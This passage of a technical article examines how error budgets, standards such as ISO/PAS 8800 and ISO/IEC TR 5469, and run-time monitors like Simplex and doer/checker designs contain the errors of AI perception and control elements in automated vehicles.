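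In practice, both groups allocate nearly all of the tolerable risk to perception. Yu and colleagues treat the risk from planning and actuators as negligible because developers can verify both thoroughly in simulation, much as Werling and colleagues trust their simple braking logic. The assumption is reasonable for a rule that brakes whenever an obstacle comes too close, but it is harder to justify for a planner that has to predict whether a pedestrian will step into the road.

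The rule for elements in series also needs a clear boundary between success and failure. Rain can shorten the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthen the car's stopping distance. Engineers might consider each change tolerable by itself, yet the car may crash when both occur. They can set the limits strictly enough that the car remains safe with every element at its limit, but this makes each element more expensive. Alternatively, they can simulate the combined effect, as Werling and colleagues do.

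### Splitting the risk by consequence and by trigger

Engineers can sometimes loosen a target by counting only the errors that would do harm. In an example that Betschinske and colleagues develop from ISO 21448, an automatic emergency brake must not cause more rear-end collisions than human drivers do. Dividing the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions gives the average distance between collisions. Needless braking on an empty road causes no collision, so it doesn't count against the target.

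Suppose the acceptable rate is one collision per million kilometres. If another vehicle is close behind in one of ten cases, and its driver cannot avoid the collision in half of those, then the car may brake needlessly once every 50,000 kilometres. The distance the car must drive without a failure to demonstrate the required rate at 95% confidence falls from about 3 million kilometres to 150,000. If the acceptable rate refers to severe injuries, the same calculation can include the probability that a collision causes one.

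Betschinske and colleagues find this decomposition well documented and ready to use, but they report several objections by Putze and colleagues. The calculation covers only one kind of hazardous behaviour, so engineers have to add the others. It treats the conditions as a simple sequence, although they may depend on one another. The probabilities can also depend on the system. For example, more drivers may cut in front of an automated car that leaves a large gap, so figures from human driving would no longer apply.

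A further decomposition separates the hazardous behaviour from the event that triggers it:

*rate of hazardous behaviour = rate of triggering events × probability of the behaviour after a trigger*

The calculation for the half-blocked lane already has this structure. Data from cars on the road can give the rate at which such lanes occur, and test-track experiments can give the probability of a failure to react. If each estimate is valid with 97.5% confidence, their product is valid with at least 95% confidence, because the two 2.5% error probabilities add up.

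The trigger can also lie inside the system. An emergency braking system may often falsely predict a collision, but its decision logic will act on only some of these predictions. If false predictions are much more common than needless braking, engineers can measure their rate more quickly. To calculate the rate of needless braking, they also need the probability that a false prediction leads to braking. They could estimate this probability by running the new software on recordings from an older car, but only if those recordings provoke the same kinds of false prediction as the new car's sensors would. According to Betschinske and colleagues, proof of this equivalence is still missing.

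Every way of shortening tests that they assessed had missing links or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace road testing. They describe their ratings as subjective. Splitting the risk by consequence has a further limit for an AI element, because the split stops at the behaviour of the whole car. It gives a permitted rate of needless braking but no permitted error rate for the camera network.

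### Budgets for individual detectors

Yu and colleagues divide the risk further, down to the camera and lidar detectors. They start from 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, a figure based on US accident rates, and consider only missed objects. They vary the permitted miss rate with distance, because missing a vehicle 30 metres ahead is more dangerous than missing one 180 metres ahead.

To measure the difference, they take pairs of vehicles from recorded motorway traffic and simulate what happens if the car behind loses track of the one in front for a second. An optimiser then searches for limits that keep the total risk within the budget and require as little test driving as possible. The resulting limits are 5.08 × 10⁻⁶ misses per hour for objects within 25 metres and 1.56 × 10⁻³ for those between 175 and 200 metres, which is about 300 times looser. These limits can exceed the overall budget because only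 a fraction of misses would lead to a collision.

For errors of degree, they limit the size of the error instead of its probability. In their example, a car at 130 km/h approaches one at 80 km/h. If the position error is at most 17 metres, the speed difference at impact stays within 50 km/h, their limit for acceptable severity. They adopt 17 metres as the general requirement, although they say that other combinations of speeds permit only smaller errors. A limit that holds at all speeds would have to be the smallest of these values.

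The miss rate must then be divided between two detectors, a camera and a lidar, whose outputs a tracker combines. Their contributions cannot simply be added, because the tracker can sometimes use data from one detector to compensate for an error in the other. The value of a better camera therefore depends on how good the lidar is. Yu and colleagues use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Each player's share is the average of what it adds across every order in which the players could join.

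Suppose a better camera detector alone reduces the tracker's miss rate by 2 percentage points, a better lidar detector alone by 5, and both together by 9. The camera adds 2 points if engineers improve it first and 4 if they improve it after the lidar, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 3. The lidar adds 5 points if they improve it first and 7 if they improve it after the camera, so its value is 6. The two values sum to the joint gain of 9.

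In the experiment, a tracker called EagerMOT combined camera and lidar detections from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. Yu and colleagues corrected each detector's misses, false positives and inaccurate boxes around objects in small steps, and measured how the tracker's output changed. They then fitted a linear model whose coefficients approximate the Shapley values. The accuracy of the lidar boxes had the largest effect on the tracker's misses, and lidar misses had nearly eight times the effect of camera misses.

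The lidar detector therefore received the stricter requirements, with 97.6% accuracy and a miss rate of 3.49%, compared with 87.8% and 9.67% for the camera. The limits on false positives are very loose, at 68% for the lidar and 74% for the camera, because false positives hardly affect misses. A car would need separate limits to avoid braking for objects that aren't there.

Yu and colleagues tested 1,000 sets of detector data that met these requirements. They report that the tracker missed objects in 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ of the frames and conclude that it satisfied the limit of 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ for distances between 25 and 50 metres. The test doesn't support this conclusion. The measured figure is more than twenty times the limit, the limit applies per hour rather than per frame, and their published frame counts give a different rate, about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. It would also be surprising if a linear model worked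 all the way from the tracker's initial miss rate of 4.8% to a target about 8,000 times lower.

The Shapley values are still useful for deciding which detector to improve first. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the detector requirements may be stricter than necessary. They leave the probability that camera and lidar fail together to future research.

### From missed stop signs to missed frames

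Developers of a camera network usually count errors in individual images, or frames, whereas a vehicle-level budget refers to events on the road. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a case study for the British standards body BSI, converts one into the other for a network that detects stop signs. The conversion has four steps:

1. A safety analysis of the vehicle sets the number of stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles.
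2. Dividing this by the number of stop signs the vehicle will meet in 1,000 miles gives the permitted probability of missing any one of them.
3. The camera records each sign in many frames. From the frame rate and the rule that the decision component uses, the system architect works out how many frames must contain a detection for the vehicle to respond safely.
4. The vehicle's top speed and its worst-case braking determine how far away it must detect the sign.

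The network must therefore detect a stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. Hawkins does not give the permitted number of missed signs or the arithmetic that leads to 95%.

Some invented figures show what that arithmetic has to include. A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) needs 50 metres to stop if it brakes gently at 2.25 m/s². If the network can first detect the sign from 80 metres away, that leaves 30 metres, or two seconds, before the car must start braking. A camera that takes ten frames a second captures 20 in that time. Suppose the car stops if the network detects the sign in at least 10 of them.

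If every frame has an independent 5% chance of a miss, the network will miss the sign in 11 or more of the 20 frames about once in two billion approaches. Suppose instead that a low sun or an overhanging branch hides one sign in 20 for the whole approach, and that the network detects all the others in every frame. The network still detects signs in 95% of frames, but the car drives past 5% of its stop signs. On a route with 100 stop signs per 1,000 miles, the car would miss five every 1,000 miles.

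Both networks satisfy the same requirement. A real network probably lies between them, since images taken a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene. The per-frame requirement therefore does not preserve the permitted probability of missing a sign from step 2 unless someone also limits how misses cluster. A limit on the number of misses during one approach would preserve it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's braking study used such a limit, with fewer than 19 misses in 150 frames.

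Correlation also reduces the value of the test data. A tester who records 2,000 signs in 20 frames each has 40,000 images, but they may provide little more evidence than 2,000 independent trials. The formula for the length of a failure-free test assumes independent events, so entering the number of frames would greatly overstate the certainty of the result.

False detections have the same problem. Hawkins requires the network to report no stop sign in more than 99% of the frames where none exists. At ten frames a second, this allows up to 360 false detections an hour. The decision component can ignore them if they are scattered, but an advertising board that resembles a stop sign could produce one in every frame and make the car brake.

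Hawkins then combines the limits on misses, false detections and position errors (at most 1.2 metres) into a single score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. Networks with the same score can make different mixtures of errors. Hawkins acknowledges that developers must therefore show that a score of 0.90 is enough to meet all three limits.

### The dispute over ISO/PAS 8800

In Hawkins's account, network developers start with requirements that a vehicle-level analysis under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 has already produced. Werling and colleagues object that, for Level 3 and above, these standards do not explain how to produce such requirements. On their reading, ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already converted the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI element. ISO 21448 suggests such a breakdown, but they find that it is vague about the method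 and merely mentions essential techniques such as simulation and sensitivity analysis. Yu and colleagues also find little quantitative guidance in ISO 21448.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not set an error rate for AI elements, and no standard could set one in advance. The permitted rate for a camera network depends on the car's speed, its other sensors and the rule that triggers the brakes, which only the vehicle's designers know. ISO 21448 offers more than general advice, since its annexes include the decompositions by consequence and by trigger, as well as an approach for redundant channels.

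The objection is too strong if it means that no method exists, because Werling and colleagues themselves provide one that leads from accident statistics to the individual sensor channels. But there is no published example that does this with real figures and that outsiders can check. Werling and colleagues use illustrative numbers, Hawkins leaves out the decisive ones, and the detector requirements of Yu and colleagues do not pass the paper's own test. BMW used its framework to obtain regulatory approval, so it presumably completed the calculation with its own data, but the publication does not include them.

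## At which point in the chain must an AI element's errors be contained?

The budget for the half-blocked lane allowed about four perception failures in ten million encounters, and no practical test of a single network can demonstrate such a low rate. Engineers therefore assume that errors will occur and decide where to stop them. They can try to prevent errors inside the AI element, check or limit its output at the interface, or let a later element or the driver absorb them. They can also keep the system out of conditions where the AI element performs badly.

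Improving the AI element itself makes its errors rarer. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on using AI in and around safety functions, recommends a design that tolerates a failure over one that relies only on better AI (the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*, 2024, is an identical edition). Training can make a network less sensitive to noise. For some networks, engineers can prove that no small disturbance of the image will change the output, but such proofs are hard to extend to large networks. Tests give a confidence interval for the error rate but no hard upper limit, and the interval holds only while the images on the road resemble the test images.

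At the interface, engineers can check the network's inputs and outputs. A brightness check will catch a covered lens, but simple limits like this are unlikely to reveal that the training images contained no cars parked at an odd angle. The network's own confidence doesn't reliably show whether an answer is right, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. More capable monitors exist, and a network that turns camera images directly into steering commands depends on them heavily because it has no interface in the middle of the chain to check.

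The example system restricts its operating conditions by staying below 60 km/h and handing over control before construction sites. This removes whole groups of errors but makes the product less useful. A component must still recognise the construction site in time, and that component is often another AI element.

### Reporting the insufficiencies that remain

When AI developers cannot remove errors, ISO/PAS 8800 requires them to report the AI system's known insufficiencies to the developers of the surrounding system, who must then mitigate them.

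Suppose the camera team finds that its network often misses cars with a low sun behind them. Once the team reports this, the vehicle developers can give more weight to radar and lidar in glare, slow the car down, or switch the function off when the sun is low. If none of these works, they have to drop the function or send the network back for more training.

The report should describe each insufficiency in terms the vehicle developers can use in calculations. "Reduced accuracy in glare" is too vague for this. If the report states that, with the sun below ten degrees, the network misses a car in 19 or more frames in one approach out of 2,000, the developers can compare that with a limit like the one in the braking study. The rule also covers only the insufficiencies the AI team knows about, so the vehicle needs some protection that doesn't depend on the report, in case testing has missed any.

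Some AI elements lie outside the vehicle. ISO/PAS 8800 covers their effects on the vehicle but not their development, and gives roadside object detection as an example. A carmaker that uses a roadside camera to check whether the lane around a bend is clear cannot retrain the camera's network, so it has to contain the network's errors at the interface or later.

### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI

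How much evidence an AI element needs depends on its role. TR 5469 offers a scheme with two scales, one for how engineers use the AI and one for how far existing methods can assure it. It presents the scheme as an example. The usage levels are easier to follow with a car in mind, and most of the illustrations in this table are additions to the original text:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Illustration |
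|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | A network detects the stopped car and triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but cannot make its decisions | A network diagnoses wear in the brakes |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A learning tool sets the thresholds of the braking logic, which then stay fixed |
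| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decision possible | A tool suggests extra test scenes to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A comfort planner follows too closely, so the emergency brake has to act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function, and unable to affect it | A voice assistant runs in its own sealed-off software partition |

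The other scale has three classes. AI belongs to Class I if engineers can develop and review it entirely under existing functional safety standards. Those standards only partly cover Class II AI, but engineers can identify additional methods to cover the rest. No known methods are sufficient for Class III. A component can span several classes. For example, the software libraries that a neural network runs on may be in Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be in Class II or III.

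At levels A to C, Class II technology needs requirements worked out for the specific case, and TR 5469 identifies no adequate set of requirements for Class III. At Level D the class makes no difference, and ordinary risk reduction is enough. The AI may even keep learning during operation, which the other levels exclude. Designers therefore have a strong incentive to move an AI element to Level D, where they must prove that it is well separated but not that it performs well.

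Industry has often taken this route. According to *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024), engineers read IEC 61508 as not recommending AI even for diagnostics, and they split the system so that a conventional monitor takes over the safety requirements of the AI component it watches. The paper also describes a prototype for mine hoists in which two conventional channels read the safety-critical signals and a learning system observes the process as an additional check. Klüver and colleagues expect the next edition of IEC 61508 to be more open to AI.

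### The standards in preparation

TR 5469 only gives information. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples of application. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in the German standards catalogue, describes the requirements part as a project intended for use alongside existing functional safety standards. The examples part has reached the committee draft stage, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* lists 11 April 2026 as the end of the comment period.

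The car specification is at an earlier stage. ISO first planned to split ISO/PAS 8800 into parts that would also be provisional specifications, but on 16 March 2026 it abandoned *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* in that form. On 7 October 2026 it registered projects for two full international standards, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* for definitions and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* for general requirements. The requirements are meant to apply to any AI technology, and later parts can refine them for machine learning and for particular applications. Registration only starts the work, so carmakers will have to rely on the 2024 specification for some time.

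### The steering limiter

The Level 2 lane-keeping system of Werling and colleagues uses a simple steering limiter to contain errors further down the chain. A network finds the lane markings, a controller computes a steering command, and the limiter cuts off any command above a fixed torque before it reaches the steering motor.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the division of labour. A 1.9-metre-wide car centred in a 3.5-metre-wide lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. On a straight road, a constant sideways acceleration *a* moves it by ½*at*² in *t* seconds. If the network loses the markings and the controller steers hard enough to produce a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², the car starts to leave its lane in less than 0.6 seconds, before most drivers could react.

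If the limiter holds the sideways acceleration to 0.5 m/s², the car takes 1.8 seconds to leave the lane. After one second, the car is 25 centimetres off course. If the driver starts to correct then, steering back at a moderate 1 m/s² stops the drift after another 13 centimetres.

ISO 26262 assigns each hazard an integrity level (ASIL) based on its ratings for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3), using a lookup table that *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces. Violent steering on a busy road would plausibly receive the worst rating on all three, which gives ASIL D. The limiter prevents that hazard, so it must meet ASIL D. A gentle drift that drivers can generally control falls below C1, so no ASIL applies, and the network that reads the lane markings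 can stay at QM, the grade for ordinary quality management.

The network still matters to the driver, who has to correct every drift. On the TR 5469 scale it would belong at Level C, since its errors determine how often the driver has to act as the safeguard. A network that drifted every two minutes would exhaust the driver and might be dangerous, even with a perfect limiter.

### Why the limiter fails when the driver looks away

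Suppose the driver is reading and needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and steer. At 0.5 m/s², the car would leave its lane long before then. To keep it within 0.8 metres for five seconds, the limiter would have to allow no more than 0.064 m/s². But the car could not then follow an ordinary motorway bend, because a bend with a radius of one kilometre already requires 0.28 m/s² at 60 km/h.

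TR 5469 describes the same drawback in general terms. A simple limit can restrict a learned component so much that its behaviour merely copies the limiter, which removes the benefit of having the component. Fixed limits also work poorly for moving systems, because whether a command is dangerous depends on the state of the system. A slight turn of the wheel that is harmless in the middle of the lane is dangerous at its edge. A limiter that took this into account would need the position of the edge, and would therefore depend on perception again.

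The rating also changes, even though the network and its error rate stay the same. If the driver is reading, the gentle drift is hard to control, so it is rated C3, which gives ASIL D when combined with the highest severity and exposure ratings.

A limiter cannot help in the half-blocked lane, where the danger is a missing braking command. A strict limiter that capped braking to protect the traffic behind from false alarms would also prevent the car from making an emergency stop. At Level 3, containment therefore has to come from other sources of information about the obstacle, or from not driving where the networks perform poorly.

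### The dispute over unrated AI elements

Carmakers also leave AI elements at QM in systems that have no such limiter. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker Qualcomm, argue that many people wrongly assume that a QM element cannot contribute to a hazard. Their example is a Level 2 function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception module rated QM decides whether the car is on a suitable road.

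The car is on a motorway-like road that runs close to a real motorway. The module mistakenly locates it on the motorway, so the system offers hands-off driving. The driver accepts, the system computes a wrong path, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or an object.

Under ISO 26262, Abbaspour and colleagues rate this error S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which corresponds to QM in the table. They add that the driver is responsible for activating the function only where it is safe. Under ISO 21448, the severity and controllability ratings are the same, but any hazard with both above zero requires an assessment of the remaining risk, however rarely the situation arises.

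The QM grade in this case is fragile, because the table gives ASIL A if the probability of being in the situation is rated medium (E3) rather than low (E2), or if C2 is changed to C3. A C3 rating is plausible, because drivers with their hands in their laps may need longer to react and, as Abbaspour and colleagues point out, may not know on which roads the function is allowed to work. Making the driver responsible is also a weak measure under the general principles that TR 5469 takes from IEC 61508, which put safe design first, protective devices second and information for users last.

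However, the case establishes less than the paper claims. Whether the hazard is acceptable depends on the remaining risk, which Abbaspour and colleagues assume exceeds the limit rather than assessing it. They show that an element rated QM can contribute to a hazard, but they do not measure how often the module makes this mistake or how often a collision follows.

Their proposed requirements show how hard it is to replace QM with something better. The module must be right at least 99% of the time under normal conditions, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must also compute its confidence at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If each result counts as a classification, 99% accuracy permits 1,800 errors in that time, while the limit on false classifications permits only one.

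At 100 km/h, even one misclassification in ten hours amounts to one per thousand kilometres, while the paper's example of a risk target is one undesired event per million kilometres. To meet that target, at most one misclassification in a thousand could lead to an undesired event, and the paper offers no evidence that the rest would be harmless. Abbaspour and colleagues call the requirements a proof of concept and expect engineers to tighten them after testing.

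There is also a good case for the QM practice. How well a network recognises roads is a question for ISO 21448, not for the QM rating under ISO 26262, and a team that applies both standards will find the motorway hazard without changing the rating. A higher rating might not help much, since the practices it requires do not show how often the module confuses two parallel roads. Engineers may reduce the risk more by building a simple safeguard they can fully verify than by putting the same effort into raising the network's rating.

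Klüver and colleagues report a proposal to give AI components their own integrity level, instead of an ordinary one or none. The level would depend on the integrity level of the function, the complexity of the input and how far the output can vary. Such a scale would at least mark the element as needing special care, though engineers would still have to measure the error rate separately.

### Freedom from interference

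Anyone who leaves an AI element at QM has to show that it cannot disturb the rated elements around it, which ISO 26262 calls freedom from interference. If the lane-keeping network is left at QM and runs on the same computer as the ASIL D torque limiter, a fault in the network's software could disable the limiter. The software could overwrite the memory in which the limiter stores its maximum torque, occupy the processor for so long that the limiter runs too late, or flood the connection to the steering motor with messages.

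Engineers prevent this with protected memory, guaranteed processor time and checks on messages, or they put the limiter on a separate chip. TR 5469 gives a sandbox or a hypervisor (software that keeps several programs apart on one computer) as an example of the separation that justifies Level D. This evidence is comparatively easy to produce because it concerns the computer rather than the network's ability to recognise things.

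But separation does not protect against a wrong answer in the correct format. In the hands-off case, the perception module wrongly reports "motorway" through the proper interface at the proper time, without corrupting memory or delaying other programs. A hypervisor would let the report through, and the rest of the system would act on it.

The QM practice is therefore sound for lane keeping with an attentive driver, where the limiter works the same way whatever the network outputs. It is unsound wherever a safety decision depends on the content of that output and nothing else verifies it. Separation alone therefore does not justify QM for the module that permits hands-off driving or for the detectors in the half-blocked lane.

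### What EU law counts as a safety component

Engineers choose an element's integrity level, but the law can classify the same element differently. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, counts "software that performs a safety function" as a safety component, as quoted by Klüver and colleagues. This covers a network that stops a robot arm when a person comes near, but it does not obviously cover one that only plans the arm's path, even if its bad plans trigger the protective stop more often.

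The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a broader definition, which covers both a component that fulfils a safety function and one whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. An element that engineers have left at QM could meet the second condition. The wording does not settle whether "malfunction" covers only faults or also functional insufficiencies, where a network works as designed but still mistakes one road for another.

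AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product can fall under the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, 2 August 2028. The Act leaves cars largely to the EU's vehicle approval rules, and legislators are to take the Act's requirements into account when they amend those rules. A carmaker therefore cannot read its obligations for a pedestrian detector directly from the Act.

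## How do monitors and backup controllers contain an AI element's errors?

The steering limiter needs no information about the road, because a fixed torque cap is enough while the driver is watching. A safeguard for the half-blocked lane has to calculate during the drive whether the car can still stop, and brake if the main controller doesn't. Engineers call this approach run-time assurance. It combines a monitor, which checks another element during operation, with a backup controller that takes over when the monitor detects danger.

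### The Simplex pattern

The best-known design is Simplex, which dates from the 1990s according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). A complex controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the system, and engineers do not have to prove that it is safe. They do have to verify a simpler backup controller and the decision module that switches between the two. At every check, the decision module goes through these steps:

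1. It takes in the state of the system, such as position and speed, and the command that the complex controller proposes.
2. It calculates the state to which that command would lead by the next check.
3. If the backup controller could still keep the system safe from there, the module passes the command on.
4. Otherwise, it gives control to the backup controller.

The module has to look ahead because breaking a safety rule can become unavoidable before it happens. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller could stop it in time.

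*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes admissible states, which satisfy all the safety constraints, from recoverable ones. The recoverable set *R* is a part of the admissible set. If the backup controller takes over anywhere in *R*, the system stays in *R* from then on. Let *x* be the current state, *u* the proposed command and *F*(*x*, *u*) the state at the next check. The decision module accepts the command only if

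*F*(*x*, *u*) ∈ *R*

Suppose the system starts in *R*. If the module accepts a command, the next state is in *R* because the module has just checked it. If the module rejects the command, the backup controller keeps the system in *R* by definition. So the system never leaves *R*, however bad the complex controller's commands are. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can replace the complex controller without repeating the proof.

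### A braking example

Suppose the complex controller is driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stopped vehicle, and the backup controller can only brake in a straight line. The brakes take *τ* = 0.3 seconds to respond and then slow the car at *b* = 6 m/s². If *v* is the speed and *d* the distance to the vehicle, the state is recoverable when

*d* ≥ *vτ* + *v*² / 2*b*

The car covers 4.5 metres during the delay and 18.75 metres while braking, so it needs 23.25 metres to stop. The decision module has to switch earlier than that because it checks only ten times a second. Before the next check, the complex controller could accelerate at 2 m/s². The car would then be 1.5 metres closer and travelling at 15.2 m/s, and it would need 23.8 metres to stop. The module must therefore switch once the distance falls below 25.3 metres.

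The proof covers every possible error of the complex controller, but it assumes that the module knows the true state and that the brakes perform as expected. The next table shows what happens if the module switches at a measured distance of 25.3 metres and one of these assumptions is wrong:

| Actual conditions | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | No collision |
| The road is wet, and the car brakes at only 3 m/s² | 10 m/s |
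| Perception places the vehicle 5 metres too far away | 5.9 m/s |
| Perception misses the vehicle, so the module never switches | 15 m/s |

Engineers could make the module always assume a wet road, but it would then switch at 44.6 metres instead of 25.3. On a dry road, the planner would have to steer around the stopped vehicle 1.3 seconds earlier to keep the backup controller from braking needlessly. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) describe the general trade-off in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. If engineers overestimate the recoverable set, the system is unsafe, and if they underestimate it, the system switches too early and loses much of the benefit of the complex controller.

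### Finding the recoverable states

A short formula is enough for one car and one stationary obstacle. For more complicated systems, engineers can calculate the recoverable set in advance or have the system simulate the backup manoeuvre at every check. According to Hobbs and colleagues, calculating the set in advance saves computing time during operation, but the calculated set is often much smaller than the true one, and the calculation can become intractable. Simulation adapts more easily to changing surroundings, but its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

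*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a system that computes, during the drive, all the positions that the car and another vehicle could reach within a short time. If the car's set of positions overlaps an obstacle or the other vehicle's set, a safety controller takes over.

Engineers may not have to verify the backup controller beforehand. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that continuous checks of this kind during operation can replace that verification. In a car, the backup controller would propose a complete stopping manoeuvre from the state the next command would lead to. The decision module would accept the command and store the manoeuvre only if the manoeuvre passed its checks. If the next manoeuvre failed the checks, the car would carry out the stored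 one. In one of their case studies, neural-network controllers keep groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding but occasionally output unsafe commands.

Jäger and colleagues warn that a small onboard computer may need longer to compute a detailed prediction than the interval between two commands. They therefore calculate parts of the recoverable set during development and, during operation, combine the parts that fit the current situation. They also provide several backup controllers, so the decision module can choose, for instance, the one that recovers fastest.

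The experimenters tested the design on a wheeled robot that follows a path, first using its equations of motion, then in a detailed simulator and finally on the real machine. A network trained by copying demonstrations drove the robot. The system stayed safe when the experimenters injected faults, and it protected the robot from the network's errors. A decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which is less than 10% of the control period. The worst case is almost 150 times the average, so an engineer who allowed only for the average would leave far too little time.

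The results are good evidence that a monitor can contain control errors on modest hardware. They don't extend to missed obstacles, because the module checks only the robot's sideways distance from its path and its heading error.

### Switching back and switching too often

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the backup controller in the traditional design keeps control permanently once it takes over. In a car, one borderline situation could therefore end automated driving for the rest of the trip. Their design returns control to the neural network and retrains it during operation to correct the behaviour that caused the switch. Carmakers could adopt the return of control more easily than the retraining, because ISO/IEC TR 5469 allows learning during operation only for AI that cannot affect the safety function.

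If the complex controller gets control back too soon, it may steer towards the same boundary again, and the system will switch rapidly between the two controllers. This switching would feel like jerky braking to passengers and would wear out the actuators. Hobbs and colleagues describe "latched" designs, which keep the backup controller in charge until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed time or a clear course.

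Another way to avoid abrupt changes is a safety filter, which alters the proposed command only as much as safety requires. Near the stopped vehicle, it would reduce the permitted speed gradually instead of switching to full braking. According to Hobbs and colleagues, such a filter eliminates the rapid alternation, but Jäger and colleagues list the same problem as a weakness of filters, because small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly. Both claims may be true, since a filter that responds smoothly when the state is known exactly can still react to measurement noise.

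### Doer, checker and fallback

Automated driving uses the same idea in the doer/checker pattern. A doer plans a path, a checker accepts or rejects it, and a fallback takes over if the checker rejects it. The checker examines the whole planned path, not only the next command.

The pattern is attractive because checking a path is much easier than finding a good one. A planner has to account for comfort, traffic rules and the intentions of other drivers. The checker only has to confirm that the path stays on the road, is within the limits of the tyres and brakes, keeps clear of every object on the perception system's list and leaves room to stop at the end. For a path of 50 points and a list of 20 objects, the clearance test takes 1,000 distance comparisons. Engineers can write the checker as ordinary software and review it line by line, without having to verify a learned planner.

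Several other checks are simple enough to verify in the same way, but each covers only some errors:

| Check | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output limit | A cap on steering torque | Commands that are dangerous in any situation | A missing command, or a moderate one at the wrong moment |
| Plausibility check | An object cannot jump five metres between two frames | Values that contradict physics, a map or another sensor | Wrong values that look reasonable |
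| Path check | The path must avoid every listed object | Errors of the planner | Objects missing from the list |
| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | An alarm for images unlike the training images | Conditions absent from the training data | Errors on ordinary images |

A plausibility check can miss a wrong value that falls within the valid range. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the standards body ASTM, gives the example of a magnetometer that reports a compass heading as a number that could be far above 360. Software can mark anything outside the range from 0 to 360 degrees as invalid, but if the aircraft is flying north and the sensor reports 90 degrees, the value passes. To catch this error, the software needs other information, such as a second sensor or the aircraft's recent path.

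### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A neural network gives an answer even for an image unlike anything in its training data. Out-of-distribution detectors are supposed to raise an alarm for such images. Some use the network's confidence in its answer. Others compare the network's internal values for the image with those for the training images. Still others use a second network that has learned to compress and reconstruct the training images, on the assumption that it will reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly.

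These detectors all measure whether an input is unusual, which is only loosely related to whether the network's answer is wrong. They may raise a needless alarm over a car with a bright advertisement on its side, which is unusual but easy for the network to detect. They may also raise no alarm when the network misses a grey car in ordinary drizzle, because the scene looks familiar. The detectors are therefore better suited to lasting changes, such as snowfall or a dirty lens, than to a single missed object. A lasting change also gives the automated car time to slow down or request a handover.

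### Checking perception

The path checker uses the object list without verifying it. If the networks miss the stopped car in the half-blocked lane, the planner's path down the middle of the lane is correct for the objects on the list, and the checker accepts it. To reject the path, the checker would have to detect the car independently.

A checker of perception can still have an easier task than the network it checks. The network must find all relevant objects, classify them and estimate their motion, whereas the checker only needs to determine whether something solid is in the space the car is about to enter. It could count the lidar reflections that come from above the road surface in the planned path and don't match any object the network has listed, and reject the path if there are more than a few. This rule needs no training images and works equally well for a car parked at an odd angle.

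However, the rule would miss a dark car that reflects little light, and a pedestrian who is still on the pavement but about to step out. It would also react to spray, exhaust fumes or a plastic bag. Engineers can lower the number of reflections that triggers braking to catch more obstacles, but then the car will brake more often for nothing. They can reduce both errors only by giving the checker better information or making it better at interpreting what it has. A checker that interprets well enough starts to resemble the perception system whose errors it is supposed to catch.

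A monitor's rule can also use an object's history. In the Tempe crash, a monitor that slowed the car for any object that stayed close to its path would not have depended on the changing classification of Elaine Herzberg. But it would also have slowed the car for many roadside objects that were never going to move.

### How good a perception monitor would have to be

The budget for the half-blocked lane allows perception to fail in 4 × 10⁻⁷ of encounters. Suppose the network misses the stopped car in one encounter out of 10,000. A monitor would then have to catch all but 0.4% of those misses, because

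10⁻⁴ × 0.004 = 4 × 10⁻⁷

This 0.4% refers only to cars that the network has missed. A monitor that catches 99.6% of all cars may catch a much smaller share of these, since whatever makes a car hard for the network to detect, such as poor light, may also make it hard for the monitor to detect.

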